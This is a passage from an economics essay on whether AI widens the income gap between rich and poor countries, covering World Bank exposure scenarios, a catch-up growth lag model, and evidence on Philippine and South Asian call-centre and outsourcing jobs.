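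The benefits could therefore arrive after the losses. Tools that work by voice call or without a connection would narrow the gap, which is why small AI matters so much to the optimistic case. But a worker can lose her job to AI without being online, because an employer or a foreign client can decide to replace her.

### Scenarios for 2035

In the World Bank's advanced scenario, AI spreads to routine manual work, including factory and farm jobs. About a quarter of occupations now count as exposed to AI. If 10 per cent of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed each year, the unexposed share will fall to 26 per cent after ten years (0.75 × 0.9^10).

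More than half of workers in low- and middle-income countries would then be in exposed jobs, up from about a sixth in the 48 countries the exercise covers. In the slower, moderate scenario, the share reaches 25 per cent, or just over 30 per cent if poorer countries also move towards the mix of occupations found in rich ones.

These are illustrations based on assumed rates, and exposure again includes jobs that AI would help. If the present ratio between the two kinds of exposure stayed the same, about 11 per cent of all workers would be in jobs at risk of automation in the advanced scenario. The true figure could be much higher, because a capable robot might do an entire manual job.

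The World Bank expects the speed of adoption to matter more than technical progress. In its calculations, rapid progress raises exposure about fourfold by 2035, while rapid adoption raises AI use nearly twentyfold. This comparison is weak because use starts so low that even a modest number of new users produces a large multiple. In the baseline scenario, the gap between rich and poorer countries in the share of people using AI widens from 24 to 46 percentage points.

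### Lost export orders

Exposure scores leave out indirect effects, including lost export orders. A woman who sews shirts may have a score near zero and still lose her job if robots in the buyer's country start sewing them.

The World Bank expects AI to have only a modest effect on employment in countries such as Ethiopia and Viet Nam, because their farm and factory jobs have low exposure to it. That expectation is reasonable for AI that does only office work. But if robots abroad can make the same goods, low exposure at home doesn't rebut the argument that AI will destroy the value of cheap labour.

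The report discusses trade separately from exposure, as one of several "cascading" effects. It warns that AI could close off call-centre work and entry-level office jobs, and that better robots could make low wages less of an advantage in manufacturing. It also expects AI to favour countries with plenty of capital and skilled workers. But AI can also make trade cheaper by translating documents and speeding up customs checks. The World Trade Organization estimates that AI could increase world trade by 34 to 37 per cent by 2040, although poor countries might get little of that increase. The World Bank considers the evidence on offshore services mixed, despite signs of weaker hiring in South Asia.

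The 4.5 per cent figure includes none of these effects. The main 2035 scenarios also keep today's mix of jobs, so they leave out any loss of export jobs. The one scenario that lets the mix change assumes that poorer countries move towards the occupations of rich ones, but lost exports could prevent that shift.

Such losses could even improve exposure figures. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 workers, 162 have jobs that AI could make more productive and 50 sew clothes for export. Half the orders then go to factories abroad that use robots, and 25 garment workers become shop assistants and drivers on lower pay. If sewing counted as unexposed and the new jobs counted as ones AI could make more productive, the share of jobs in that second group would rise from 16.2 to 18.7 per cent, the same as in high-income countries.

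## The view that AI's gains arrive too late to prevent divergence

AI could raise incomes in every country and still leave poor countries further behind, if rich countries put it to productive use years earlier. Economists call a growing ratio of rich to poor incomes "divergence". This differs from the absolute loss in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, where workers in poor countries end up with less than before.

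Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, even though the inventions of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached Mali. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes this comparison and presents a model of how AI could open a similar gap within 25 years. Its only assumptions are that AI makes rich countries grow faster and that poor countries get the same boost some years later.

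### How automation raises growth

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, sets out the equations. As in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, production is a long list of tasks and machines do a share of them, here called *f* instead of *a*. If *K* is the stock of machines and *L* is the number of workers, adjusted for their productivity, output is

*Y* = (*K*/*f*)^*f* × (*L*/(1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

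Every task is necessary, so while people still do many of them, each extra machine adds less to output than the one before. Once machines do every task, doubling the machines doubles output, and the economy can grow as fast as it can build more of them.

In rich countries, *f* follows an S-curve over 15 years. It rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest tasks are left. Growth starts at 2 per cent a year and reaches 18 per cent under full automation. In between, Latham-Proença uses an approximation,

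growth = 0.07 × (0.23/0.07)^*u* − 0.05

where *u* is the share of today's human tasks that machines have taken over. Growth is 7.7 per cent when *u* is a half and 12.1 per cent when it is three-quarters.

Latham-Proença calls the 18 per cent a benchmark, not an estimate. It comes from a numerical scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, people invest 56 per cent of output, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. New investment therefore adds 28 per cent to the stock of machines and wear removes 10 per cent, leaving growth of 18 per cent. If people invested only a quarter of output, growth would fall to 2.5 per cent.

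### Why a gap in years becomes a gap in income

Suppose two countries follow exactly the same growth path, one ten years behind the other. The leader is then richer by ten years' growth. If both grow at a steady 2 per cent, compounded continuously, the leader is 22 per cent richer (e^0.2 ≈ 1.22). At a steady 18 per cent, it is about six times as rich (e^1.8 ≈ 6.05), although the follower is still ten years behind. Coefficient Giving compares this to a bicycle race, where riders thirty seconds apart are separated by many more metres on a fast descent than on the flat.

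The model applies this idea to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, which it groups with the leaders. It compares their incomes if the AI boost arrives at once with their incomes if it arrives ten years late. Ordinary growth of 2.5 per cent a year is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the ratio between the two incomes. The logarithm of that ratio is the total boost over the previous ten years. Once the boost has been at its full 16 percentage points for a decade, the ratio is e^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95.

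This table gives the incomes that the equations imply.

| Years since take-off began | Growth in rich countries | Income per person in poorer countries, no lag | Income per person, ten-year lag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | $4,200 | $4,200 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.4% | $5,000 | $4,800 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 12.2% | $7,600 | $5,400 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 18% | $16,900 | $6,400 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 18% | $42,700 | $9,700 | 4.4 |
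| 25 | 18% | $108,000 | $21,800 | 5.0 |

After 25 years, people in the delayed countries have about a fifth of the income they would have had without the lag. They are still more than five times as rich as when they started, while incomes in rich countries rise about 23-fold.

### Where the ten years come from

A firm automates a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a person. Suppose the cost of machines, relative to the cost of labour, is *R* times as high in a poor country as in a rich one. If machine costs halve every *h* years, the poor country has to wait for enough halvings to cancel *R*. The number of halvings *n* satisfies 2^*n* = *R*, so the lag is

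*D* = *h* × log2(*R*)

With a tenfold disadvantage, *n* is 3.32. If costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years, and each doubling of *R* adds three years.

Low wages are one reason for the disadvantage. Coefficient Giving imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker, who costs $65,000 a year in Seattle and $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. An employer in Seattle would switch once the robot cost less than $65,000, and one in Lilongwe once it cost less than $2,000. If the robot's cost kept halving at the same rate, the switch in Lilongwe would come 15 years later. But the formula uses the cost of the work, not the wage, and a worker with poor equipment gets less done in a year. If the worker in Lilongwe did a third as much, the wait would be about ten years.

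Capital is also more expensive in poor countries, because interest rates are higher and firms may struggle to get the dollars to import machines. And machines need electricity, engineers, and managers who can reorganize a business around them. Nearly half of people in sub-Saharan Africa lack dependable power, according to the news summary *IMF Says AI Could Boost Africa's Economy by 4%*. A robot that stands idle half the time for lack of power costs roughly twice as much per hour of work, which would add three years to the lag.

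Poor countries have fewer office tasks to automate, a further reason that the formula leaves out. Banking, law and software make up much of American output, while Mali depends heavily on farming and mining, so the first wave of automation would raise output more in the United States.

The formula also implies that very fast technical progress would leave poor countries less far behind. If machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the lag would shrink to five years, the take-off would take half as long, and the final ratio would be 2.2 instead of 4.95. This assumes that poor countries' cost disadvantage would stay the same, which it might not, because a country can't build power lines faster just because robots have become cheaper.

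### How fast earlier technologies spread

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) studies 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. For each technology, it fits a curve to each country's use over time. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means the country used it less intensively once it arrived.

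New technologies now reach countries much sooner after they are invented. The average delay across countries was 130 years for mechanized spindles, 57 for tractors, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Delays also shortened faster outside the West, so poor countries have been catching up in how soon they get new technologies.

Intensity of use, by contrast, has diverged. In non-Western countries it averages 47 per cent of the Western level, and the gap is wider for newer technologies than for older ones. When Comin and Mestieri put the trends in arrival and use into a growth model, they accounted for about 75 per cent of the increase in the income gap between 1820 and 2000. The late arrival of technology explained about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, quicker arrival would have narrowed the gap if use had not diverged. Comin and Mestieri don't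 try to explain why use diverged.

Latham-Proença bases the ten-year lag partly on estimates that the slowest tenth of countries got the internet and personal computers at least six years after the fastest tenth, and mobile phones at least eight years after. Latham-Proença treats these gaps as the delay between rich and poor countries and adds a few years for less intensive use. This is a rough reading, since the gap between fast and slow adopters isn't the same as the gap between rich and poor countries.

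Phones and computers may also be the wrong comparison for robots. By the same measure, the spread is 19 years for the oxygen furnace, a steelmaking technology invented in 1950, and 45 years for the tractor. A 20-year lag would eventually raise the income ratio to about 25.

Less intensive use may be a bigger problem than late arrival, because a country that uses a technology half as much may never complete the curve. If a poor country automated half of its human tasks and then stopped, its growth boost would be 5.7 percentage points instead of 16, and its income would keep falling further behind the no-lag path. The ratio of no-lag income to actual income would double about every seven years while rapid growth lasted. Latham-Proença accepts that no value of *D* can reproduce this widening gap, and that counting low intensity as a few extra years of delay is a simplification.

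AI might spread faster than tractors and telephones did. Firms adopted those for fairly ordinary profits, and they would have more reason to hurry if AI offered much larger ones. AI could also supply some of the engineering advice they lack. But supplying electricity takes time even when profits are high, and robot makers with a long queue of buyers would probably sell first to countries where a robot replaces a worker who costs $65,000 a year.

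### Money that leaves in the meantime

The lag model has no trade or capital flows, so poor countries grow at their usual 2.5 per cent until the boost arrives. Alonso and colleagues find that poor countries could do worse than that while they wait.

In the model, a rich country's robots per worker divided by a poor country's equals the ratio of their wages raised to the power σ, which measures how easily robots replace people. If wages differ tenfold, robots per worker differ tenfold when σ is 1 but a thousandfold when σ is 3. Across 43 countries in 2010, manufacturing wages that were 1 per cent higher went with about 1.65 per cent more robots per worker. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that high wages encourage automation.

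Better robots are therefore worth most where wages are already high, so savers in the poor country send their money abroad. When σ is 3, the poor country's stock of ordinary capital shrinks for an extended period, and its wages and output fall for a time. A higher world interest rate would also make the poor country's own robots more expensive to finance, which lengthens the lag in Latham-Proença's formula.

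A government could try to stop capital from leaving. In a model by Alonso and colleagues, a poor country closed to capital flows avoids most of the disruption but loses almost all of the long-run gain in consumption, because its savers can no longer own a share of the rich country's robots. That gain would matter little to a farmer with no savings, who might be better off if the capital stayed.

The divergence is smaller if robots replace only unskilled workers. The rich country's output per person then rises by about 23 per cent in the long run, compared with 39 per cent if robots replace all workers. The gain is smaller because skilled workers become a bottleneck, which limits how much it is worth investing in robots.

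### If growth is slower

Coefficient Giving concedes that its argument becomes much less important if AI can't automate physical work. Automation in rich countries would then stop at a fairly low level, and poor countries could use their many young workers to specialize in physical work for export. In the model, stopping automation at half of the tasks humans do today cuts the final income ratio from 4.95 to 1.8.

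Many economists expect much slower growth even with capable robots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts and other forecasters, between October 2025 and February 2026. In one scenario, AI in 2030 could run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance. Their median forecast for American growth in 2050 under it was 3.5 per cent a year, with an 80 per cent range from 1 to 7 per cent.

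| Rich countries' growth after the take-off | Income ratio caused by a ten-year lag |
|---|---|
| 3.5% (economists' median, rapid AI progress) | 1.2 |
| 7% (top of economists' range) | 1.6 |
| 7.7% (half of human tasks automated) | 1.8 |
| 12.1% (three-quarters automated) | 2.7 |
| 18% (full automation) | 5.0 |

The main disagreement is therefore about how much growth capable machines would bring. Some economists in the survey pointed out that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and robot factories take years to build, and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The lag model's case for faster growth is that no earlier technology could do every task, including making more machines. But the model assumes full automation within 15 years, so someone who expects construction to delay automation has little reason to accept its 18 per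 cent figure.

Forecasts for poor countries are also modest. *Unlocking the Potential*, an IMF paper by Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), estimates that AI could raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by 0.2 to 2.1 per cent over a decade. At best, this would add about 4 per cent to the region's output. The low estimate assumes that today's shortages of electricity, internet access and skills continue, and the high one assumes much faster adoption.

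These estimates are higher for the first ten years than those of the lag model, in which poor countries gain nothing from AI during that time. The large differences come later. Schindler and colleagues still share the worry about divergence, because the gains they estimate for poor countries under current conditions are smaller than those for richer economies.

### Poorer than others, richer than before

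Incomes in poor countries rose substantially in the past even as they fell further behind those in rich countries. Between 1820 and 2000, average income rose almost fivefold outside the West and 18.5-fold within it, according to the historical data that Comin and Mestieri use. The lag model produces a similar pattern in 25 years instead of 180. If the income of the household with the maize field and the market stall kept pace with the average, it would rise from $170 a month to about $880.

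An average can't show whether a household that depends on informal or subsistence work would share in the growth. The model treats 5.4 billion people as one economy and leaves out who owns the machines. A mine run by robots could raise a country's output while nearby farmers earned no more than before. Many workers could therefore suffer the absolute losses that Korinek and Stiglitz describe even while their country's average income rose.

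People can also live better without their country catching up with richer ones. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* gives the example of M-Pesa, a mobile money service in East Africa that reduced poverty and helped families through emergencies. There is much weaker evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy. AI could have a similar effect if it improves diagnosis and weather forecasts but does little for industry. The optimistic view about scarce expertise and the pessimistic view about divergence could then both be right.

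How long the gap would last depends on whether growth stays high after the take-off and on what drives it. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap stays about fivefold. If the boost fades, poor countries keep growing fast for a while after rich ones have slowed down, and the gap closes. The gap could also close while growth stayed high, if that growth came mainly from ideas that anyone can copy. Growth that depends on robots and power plants is harder to copy because poor countries have to pay for each one.

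## Whether AI replaces offshore office work or expands it

If AI is destroying the value of cheap labour, offshore office jobs should be among the first to disappear. But AI could also make offshore workers better value for money and bring them more work. The Philippines is a good test case, since its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

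### A wage gap minus the costs of distance

A company sends calls abroad when it saves more on wages than it loses through misunderstandings with customers, overnight shifts, and training people to support products they may never have used. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that call-centre workers earn $243 to $1,948 a month in the Philippines and about $2,866 on average in the United States.

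Suppose a call-center agent costs $2,866 a month in the United States and $700 in Manila, where the costs of distance add another $900. Each agent handles 1,000 calls a month. AI could change the cost per call in several ways.

| Invented example | Cost per call, United States | Cost per call, Manila | Saving from offshoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $2.87 | $1.60 | $1.27 |
| AI makes all agents 15% more productive | $2.49 | $1.39 | $1.10 |
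| AI also halves the costs of distance | $2.49 | $1.00 | $1.49 |
| AI handles calls alone for $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |

If AI only makes everybody faster, offshoring saves less on each call because the call takes less labour. If AI also helps Filipino agents learn the product and write like Americans, offshoring becomes more attractive than before. Once software can handle the call alone, companies no longer save on wages by sending it offshore.

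Some evidence suggests that cheaper translation increases trade. When eBay began to translate listings automatically about a decade ago, its exports rose by 17.5 per cent, according to research that Rogelberg cites. The economist Emma Harrington told Rogelberg that something similar could now be happening with labour. But AI may supply the service as well as the translation, whereas eBay still needed sellers to supply the goods.

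### How much demand has to grow

As in the claims office, the volume of work has to grow to keep everyone employed. If AI makes 100 agents in a Manila call centre 15 per cent more productive, 87 can handle the same number of calls. The centre would employ 96 people if calls rose by 10 per cent, 100 if they rose by 15 per cent, and 109 if they rose by 25 per cent.

Whether the calls come depends partly on the price. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If productivity rises by a proportion *g*, and savings on labour reduce only a share *m* of the price, the elasticity needed to keep employment constant is

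ln(1 + *g*) / −ln(1 − *m* × *g*/(1 + *g*))

If labour is the only cost and the client gets the whole saving, *m* is 1 and the elasticity has to be 1. If labour makes up 60 per cent of the price, the elasticity has to be 1.7. If the outsourcing company also keeps half of the saving, the elasticity has to be 3.5, which is a lot to expect.

An outsourcing company that bills by the hour loses revenue when its agents get faster, unless it raises its rates, while one that charges for each problem solved can keep the savings. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) says clients are increasingly paying for results instead of hours. This shift gives outsourcing companies a stronger reason to automate, and it may slow the fall in prices that is supposed to bring in more work.

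Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks demand is growing fast enough. Slok compares call centres to coal in the nineteenth century, when more efficient steam engines led people to burn more of it, a pattern known as the Jevons paradox. By the same logic, cheaper calls would let companies serve more customers in more markets. A forum essay, *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, argues instead that there is "a lump of calls to answer" and that companies will want them answered as cheaply as possible.

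The essay seems right about much of the work. People call a bank because a card has stopped working, and cards won't fail more often because calls have become cheaper for the bank. Slok's argument fits sales calls better, or small companies that couldn't previously afford telephone support. The comparison with coal also assumes that people remain part of the process. An efficient engine still burns coal, but software that handles a call by itself needs no agent, so jobs could disappear even if the number of calls grows.

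Offshore centres can also grow by taking work from centres in rich countries. Two per cent of American customer service jobs is about 55,000 jobs, almost as many as Philippine contact centres added in 2025. Employment in Manila can therefore grow even if total demand for agents is falling.

### Agents with an AI assistant

The best-known evidence that AI helps these workers is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), which studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by chat to small American businesses. About 89 per cent worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. An AI tool built on GPT-3, an early language model, read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

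The company introduced the tool mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and agents on the same team got it at different times because training places were limited. The researchers could therefore compare each agent's change in performance with that of colleagues who didn't have the tool yet. Managers chose who got it first, which could bias the result, but a small randomized pilot gave similar estimates.

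With the tool, agents solved 15 per cent more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30 per cent, while the best agents gained little and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Those who had followed its suggestions closely stayed faster when it broke down, so they had probably learned from it.

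These results support the idea that AI reduces the disadvantages of distance. Agents' English became more fluent, especially in the Philippines. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often, and fewer new agents quit. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found shorter chats and happier customers. But it found no fall in the number of customers who came back for more help, and some evidence that AI disrupted the best agents' routines.

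But Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on how many people the company hired. A 15 per cent productivity gain is compatible with a centre of 100 people shrinking to 87 or growing to 109. The tool they studied was also designed to leave the human agent in charge, and AI can now do more of the job by itself.

### When AI holds the conversation

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested AI that talks to people without a human agent, using 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

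Of the applicants assigned to AI, 9.73 per cent got an offer, compared with 8.70 per cent of those assigned to a person. The AI group was also 17 per cent more likely to start the job and stay for at least a month. The recruiters had expected AI to do worse. Given the choice, 78 per cent of applicants picked the AI. Jabarian and Henkel added in a 2026 revision that the people hired through AI were no less productive. After the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

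The AI system failed technically in 7 per cent of its interviews, and 5 per cent of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to a machine. The company had automated a large task, but it still needed recruiters to judge the interviews, and they took longer to judge ones they hadn't conducted. As a result, hiring took a median of 22 days instead of 19.

The cost estimates help explain why cheap labour offers some protection. They are stylized figures based on the company's costs and on published prices for a similar AI service. A human interview costs $2.48 in a low-wage country and $6.37 in a high-wage one, while an AI interview costs $1.30, $2.06 or $3.03, depending on the supplier and features. Setting up the AI costs $10,000. The number of interviews needed to recover that cost is

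10,000 / (cost of human interview − cost of AI interview)

With the cheapest AI, an employer breaks even after 1,972 interviews in the high-wage country and 8,475 in the low-wage one. With the most expensive AI, the high-wage employer breaks even after 2,994 interviews, and the low-wage employer never does.

So AI should replace call-centre workers in rich countries first, as the lag model would predict. But offshore workers are protected only by a difference of a dollar or two per conversation, and the price of AI has been falling quickly. The forum essay puts the cost of an AI call at pennies, which was too low for voice in 2025, when a ten-minute conversation cost about 80 cents at the cheapest list price. Even that is less than the $2 to $10 the essay gives for a human call.

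Some companies have already gone much further than giving workers an AI assistant. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that the company had cut 4,000 customer service roles, leaving 5,000 people who share the work with AI agents. Salesforce would need 80 per cent more customer service work to restore the lost jobs at the new level of productivity.

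The number of calls that AI answers can overstate its effect on jobs, because it usually takes the easy ones. *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that human agents in South Africa now get the harder problems, which take longer. If half of all calls take 4 minutes and the other half take 12, AI that answers every short call handles half the calls but only a quarter of the work. More capable AI would start to answer the long calls too.

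### Why the job counts disagree

Global call-centre headcount is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, and the latest fall was the steepest. Before that run, it had not fallen year on year since at least 2009.

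*AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that contact centres in the Philippines employed 1.68 million people in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024. In South Asia, by contrast, the World Bank (2025) found that listings for the jobs that AI could most easily replace fell by around 20 per cent relative to other occupations.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
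| Revelio Labs | Call-centre workers worldwide | Since December 2023 | −5.3% |
| Ayeng | Philippine contact-centre workers | 2024 to 2025 | +4% |
| Rogelberg | Philippine outsourcing workers | 2016 to 2025 | Nearly doubled |
| World Bank | South Asian listings for the most replaceable jobs, relative to other jobs | Since ChatGPT's release | About −20% |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Rogelberg repeats Slok's figure of 2 million Philippine call-centre workers, but that is close to the total for the whole outsourcing industry, including accounting, software and health records. Contact centres make up about 89 per cent of the industry. Employment nearly doubled over a decade, most of which came before ChatGPT.

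Geography explains more, because the decline that Revelio measures began in high-income countries. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7 per cent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures in Contact Center Pipeline (2026). If rich countries had 6 million call-centre workers and lost 10 per cent of them, while other countries had 4 million and gained 2 per cent, the world total would fall by 5.2 per cent. Geography can't be the full explanation, though, because Revelio also finds that call centres in middle-income countries have stalled or shrunk since ChatGPT's release, while other office work there has kept growing.

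The Philippines may be doing better than its competitors. The data sources also differ. Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles, which leave out some workers and may be slow to show that someone has left a job. The Philippine numbers come from industry associations, which have an interest in showing that outsourcing is healthy.

The South Asian result instead measures job listings, which show how many people employers want to hire. The 20 per cent fall is relative to listings for other jobs, so it could occur without any absolute decline. If listings for other jobs rose from 100 to 125 while those for exposed jobs stayed at 100, the relative fall would be 20 per cent. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* also reports that listings for call-centre agents fell by 24 per cent relative to those for machine operators. The group of jobs whose listings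 fell in relative terms also included software developers, accountants and proofreaders.

Listings for lawyers, teachers and other exposed workers whom AI is more likely to help followed the same trend as listings for less exposed jobs. This is consistent with AI having caused the fall. But the fall began immediately after ChatGPT's release, before most employers could have reorganized their work around it. The end of the post-pandemic technology hiring boom probably explains some of it.

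National unemployment figures are less informative. Slok argues that large-scale displacement would show up first in India and the Philippines, but Rogelberg reports in an update that unemployment fell in both between 2021 and July 2026. The recovery from the pandemic could easily hide job losses in an industry with 1.9 million workers, and a former agent who starts selling food still counts as employed.

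Exports and jobs can also move in opposite directions. In a presentation, the World Bank (2026) finds that as South Asian outsourcing rapidly adopted AI, exports surged while younger workers with upper-middle skills lost jobs. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused either change, but the pattern suggests that export revenue is not a reliable guide to whether workers' jobs are safe.

### The Philippine slowdown

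Job growth in the Philippine outsourcing industry is slowing. Employment grew by 8.2 per cent in 2023, according to Ammachchi, and by about 4 per cent in 2025. *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026) reports that the main industry body, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), expects 1.96 million workers in 2026 and 1.99 million in 2027. That would be growth of about 3 per cent in 2026 and 1.5 per cent in 2027.

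In July 2026, IBPAP cut its 2028 targets from 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue to 1.85–2.14 million workers and $43.3–50.5 billion. The low end of the worker target would mean fewer jobs than in 2025. IBPAP (2026) presents the change as a move "from capacity to capability", with fewer but more valuable workers than it once planned.

The numbers don't really support that description. The old targets implied revenue of $23,600 per worker. The new ones imply $23,400 at the low end and $23,600 at the high end, so IBPAP has cut its jobs and revenue targets by about the same proportion. It expects to sell less than planned, rather than to sell as much with fewer people.

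AI is only one possible reason. Cruz also mentions slower decisions by foreign buyers and competition from countries such as South Africa, Egypt, Vietnam and Colombia. The old target may also have been unrealistic. The Straits Times calculates that employment would have had to grow by 9.6 per cent a year to reach it, while reaching the new upper target would take about 4 per cent.

Official headcounts may miss some of the losses. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", which means they have no work for up to six months but are not formally dismissed. Former employees of the outsourcing company TTEC say it did this to at least 1,500 people after a client ended its contract. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the industry's workers, but nobody knows how many similar cases there are.

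### American measures against offshore call centres

US politics could reduce offshore jobs even if AI stopped improving. The Straits Times cites the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill and Federal Communications Commission proposals to bring work back to the country. Clients may postpone expansion abroad even before any new rule takes effect. In June 2026, at least one Philippine outsourcing executive already expected a difficult period, according to The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026).

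Comparing clients by country is one way to separate the effects of American restrictions from those of AI. The restrictions should mainly reduce work for American companies, whereas AI should also reduce work for British and Australian ones. A fall only in work for American companies would suggest that the restrictions caused it.

Offshoring restrictions and automation could also reinforce each other. In the example where a call costs $2.49 in the United States and $1.00 in Manila, suppose software can handle it for $1.50. The client would keep using agents in Manila. But if a new rule added 80 cents to each offshore call, the Manila price would rise to $1.80, and the client would switch to software instead of American agents. A measure meant to protect American jobs would then mostly speed up automation, unless it also restricted the use of AI.

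### Freelancers and data labellers

Freelancers who sell writing, design or programming to foreign clients have less protection than call-centre staff, because a client can stop ordering from them without ending a contract or giving notice. Early in the spread of generative AI, Rest of World interviewed outsourced workers, including call-centre operators in Manila, programmers in Lahore and designers in Cairo. Many said the technology was already changing demand for their work and making their income less stable, although some were using it to stay competitive. The interviews can't show how common either experience is.

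AI has also created some offshore work. In Kenya and elsewhere, data labellers tag images, transcribe speech and grade AI systems' answers so that developers can train the systems. New tasks like these can offset displacement, but they are an uncertain basis for a career because labellers often depend on short projects for a few foreign companies. As AI becomes able to do simple labelling, developers need more help from specialists such as doctors and programmers, and less from people whose main qualification is good English.

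Advanced AI would threaten the more complex work too. IBPAP hopes to grow in finance, engineering and health information, but people also do these jobs remotely. The jobs that remain might mostly be ones where customers want a person. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist quoted by Rogelberg, expects some companies to keep human agents for this reason even if AI can solve every problem. That could preserve some jobs, but probably only a small part of an industry that grew because it was cheap.

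### Fewer ways in

Call centres have been one of the most reliable routes into formal office work in poorer countries, especially for women and young people. They usually require good English but not years of experience, and few other formal employers will hire someone on that basis. The World Bank considers young workers with a moderate education the most vulnerable to AI in South Asia.

Call-centre workers who leave seldom move into better-paid work. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, only 10.8 per cent of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Actual outcomes may be worse than these figures, which come from online profiles, because someone who leaves to run a market stall may never update theirs.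 When call-centre workers lose their wages, street traders and farming relatives can lose income too.

Layoffs are a poor measure of jobs lost to AI because employers can cut jobs by not replacing everyone who quits. Philstar's *Contact centers post slowing attrition rate* (2024) puts voluntary departures from Philippine contact centres at 31 per cent in 2022, and the newspaper Malaya gives a later figure of around 40 per cent. At the later rate, a centre that needs 87 agents instead of 100 can hire 27 replacements for the 40 who leave and lay off no one.

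The effect on newcomers is much larger. Suppose a call-centre industry has 100 workers and 40 leave their jobs each year, of whom 25 go to another call centre and 15 leave the industry. It normally needs 15 newcomers a year. If AI reduces the number of workers needed by 13, the industry hires only 2 newcomers that year. Nobody loses a job, but very few young people can enter the industry. If AI also makes agents less likely to quit, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, even fewer places open up.

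This matters most where the population is young. The World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* finds that the region already creates jobs too slowly for its growing working-age population. An industry that stays the same size employs a smaller share of each new generation.

Whether AI helps or hurts beginners depends on how employers use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant helps beginners most, which should make them more attractive to hire. But the World Bank's presentation reports gains for experienced workers in South Asia and hiring losses at entry level. Both results make sense if an assistant helps beginners with the whole job, while a chatbot takes over the simple calls they used to learn on. The Straits Times recommends paid apprenticeships for this reason, although companies have little incentive to train workers who may soon leave for a competitor.

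### What would settle the question

Headcounts alone can't show whether AI, competition, politics or ordinary changes in demand caused a change in employment. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know, for each client, the number of problems customers brought, the share that AI solved alone, the paid hours of human work and the price. Outsourcing companies already have most of this information. Researchers could then compare clients that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late.

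If Slok is right, human hours should rise after adoption, because lower prices bring in more work than AI takes over. If the number of problems solved rises while human hours fall, AI is expanding the service but replacing workers. Researchers would also need to include clients' offices in rich countries, or they might mistake a job that moved from Ohio to Manila for one that AI created.

Records of new hires by age and experience would show whether companies are hiring fewer beginners, even before total employment falls. Household surveys that follow the same people for several years could show where workers go after leaving these jobs and what they earn. Company records and online profiles are not enough for this, because many of these workers will end up in informal work.

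## Whether automation in rich countries takes factory work from poor ones

Factories in rich countries have used industrial robots, mostly programmable arms that weld, paint, pack or assemble, for decades, so economists can check whether robots have already harmed workers abroad instead of relying on forecasts. So far, they have found that robots reduced some poorer countries' exports and increased others', depending on what work the robots took over.

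### One robot, two effects on orders

Suppose an American factory makes 100,000 washing machines a year. Each contains $60 of parts from a poorer country, so the factory spends $6 million a year on them. Of the $60, $20 pays for a bundle of wires that workers assemble by hand. The factory then buys robots that let it cut its price by 10 per cent, and sales rise by 23 per cent.

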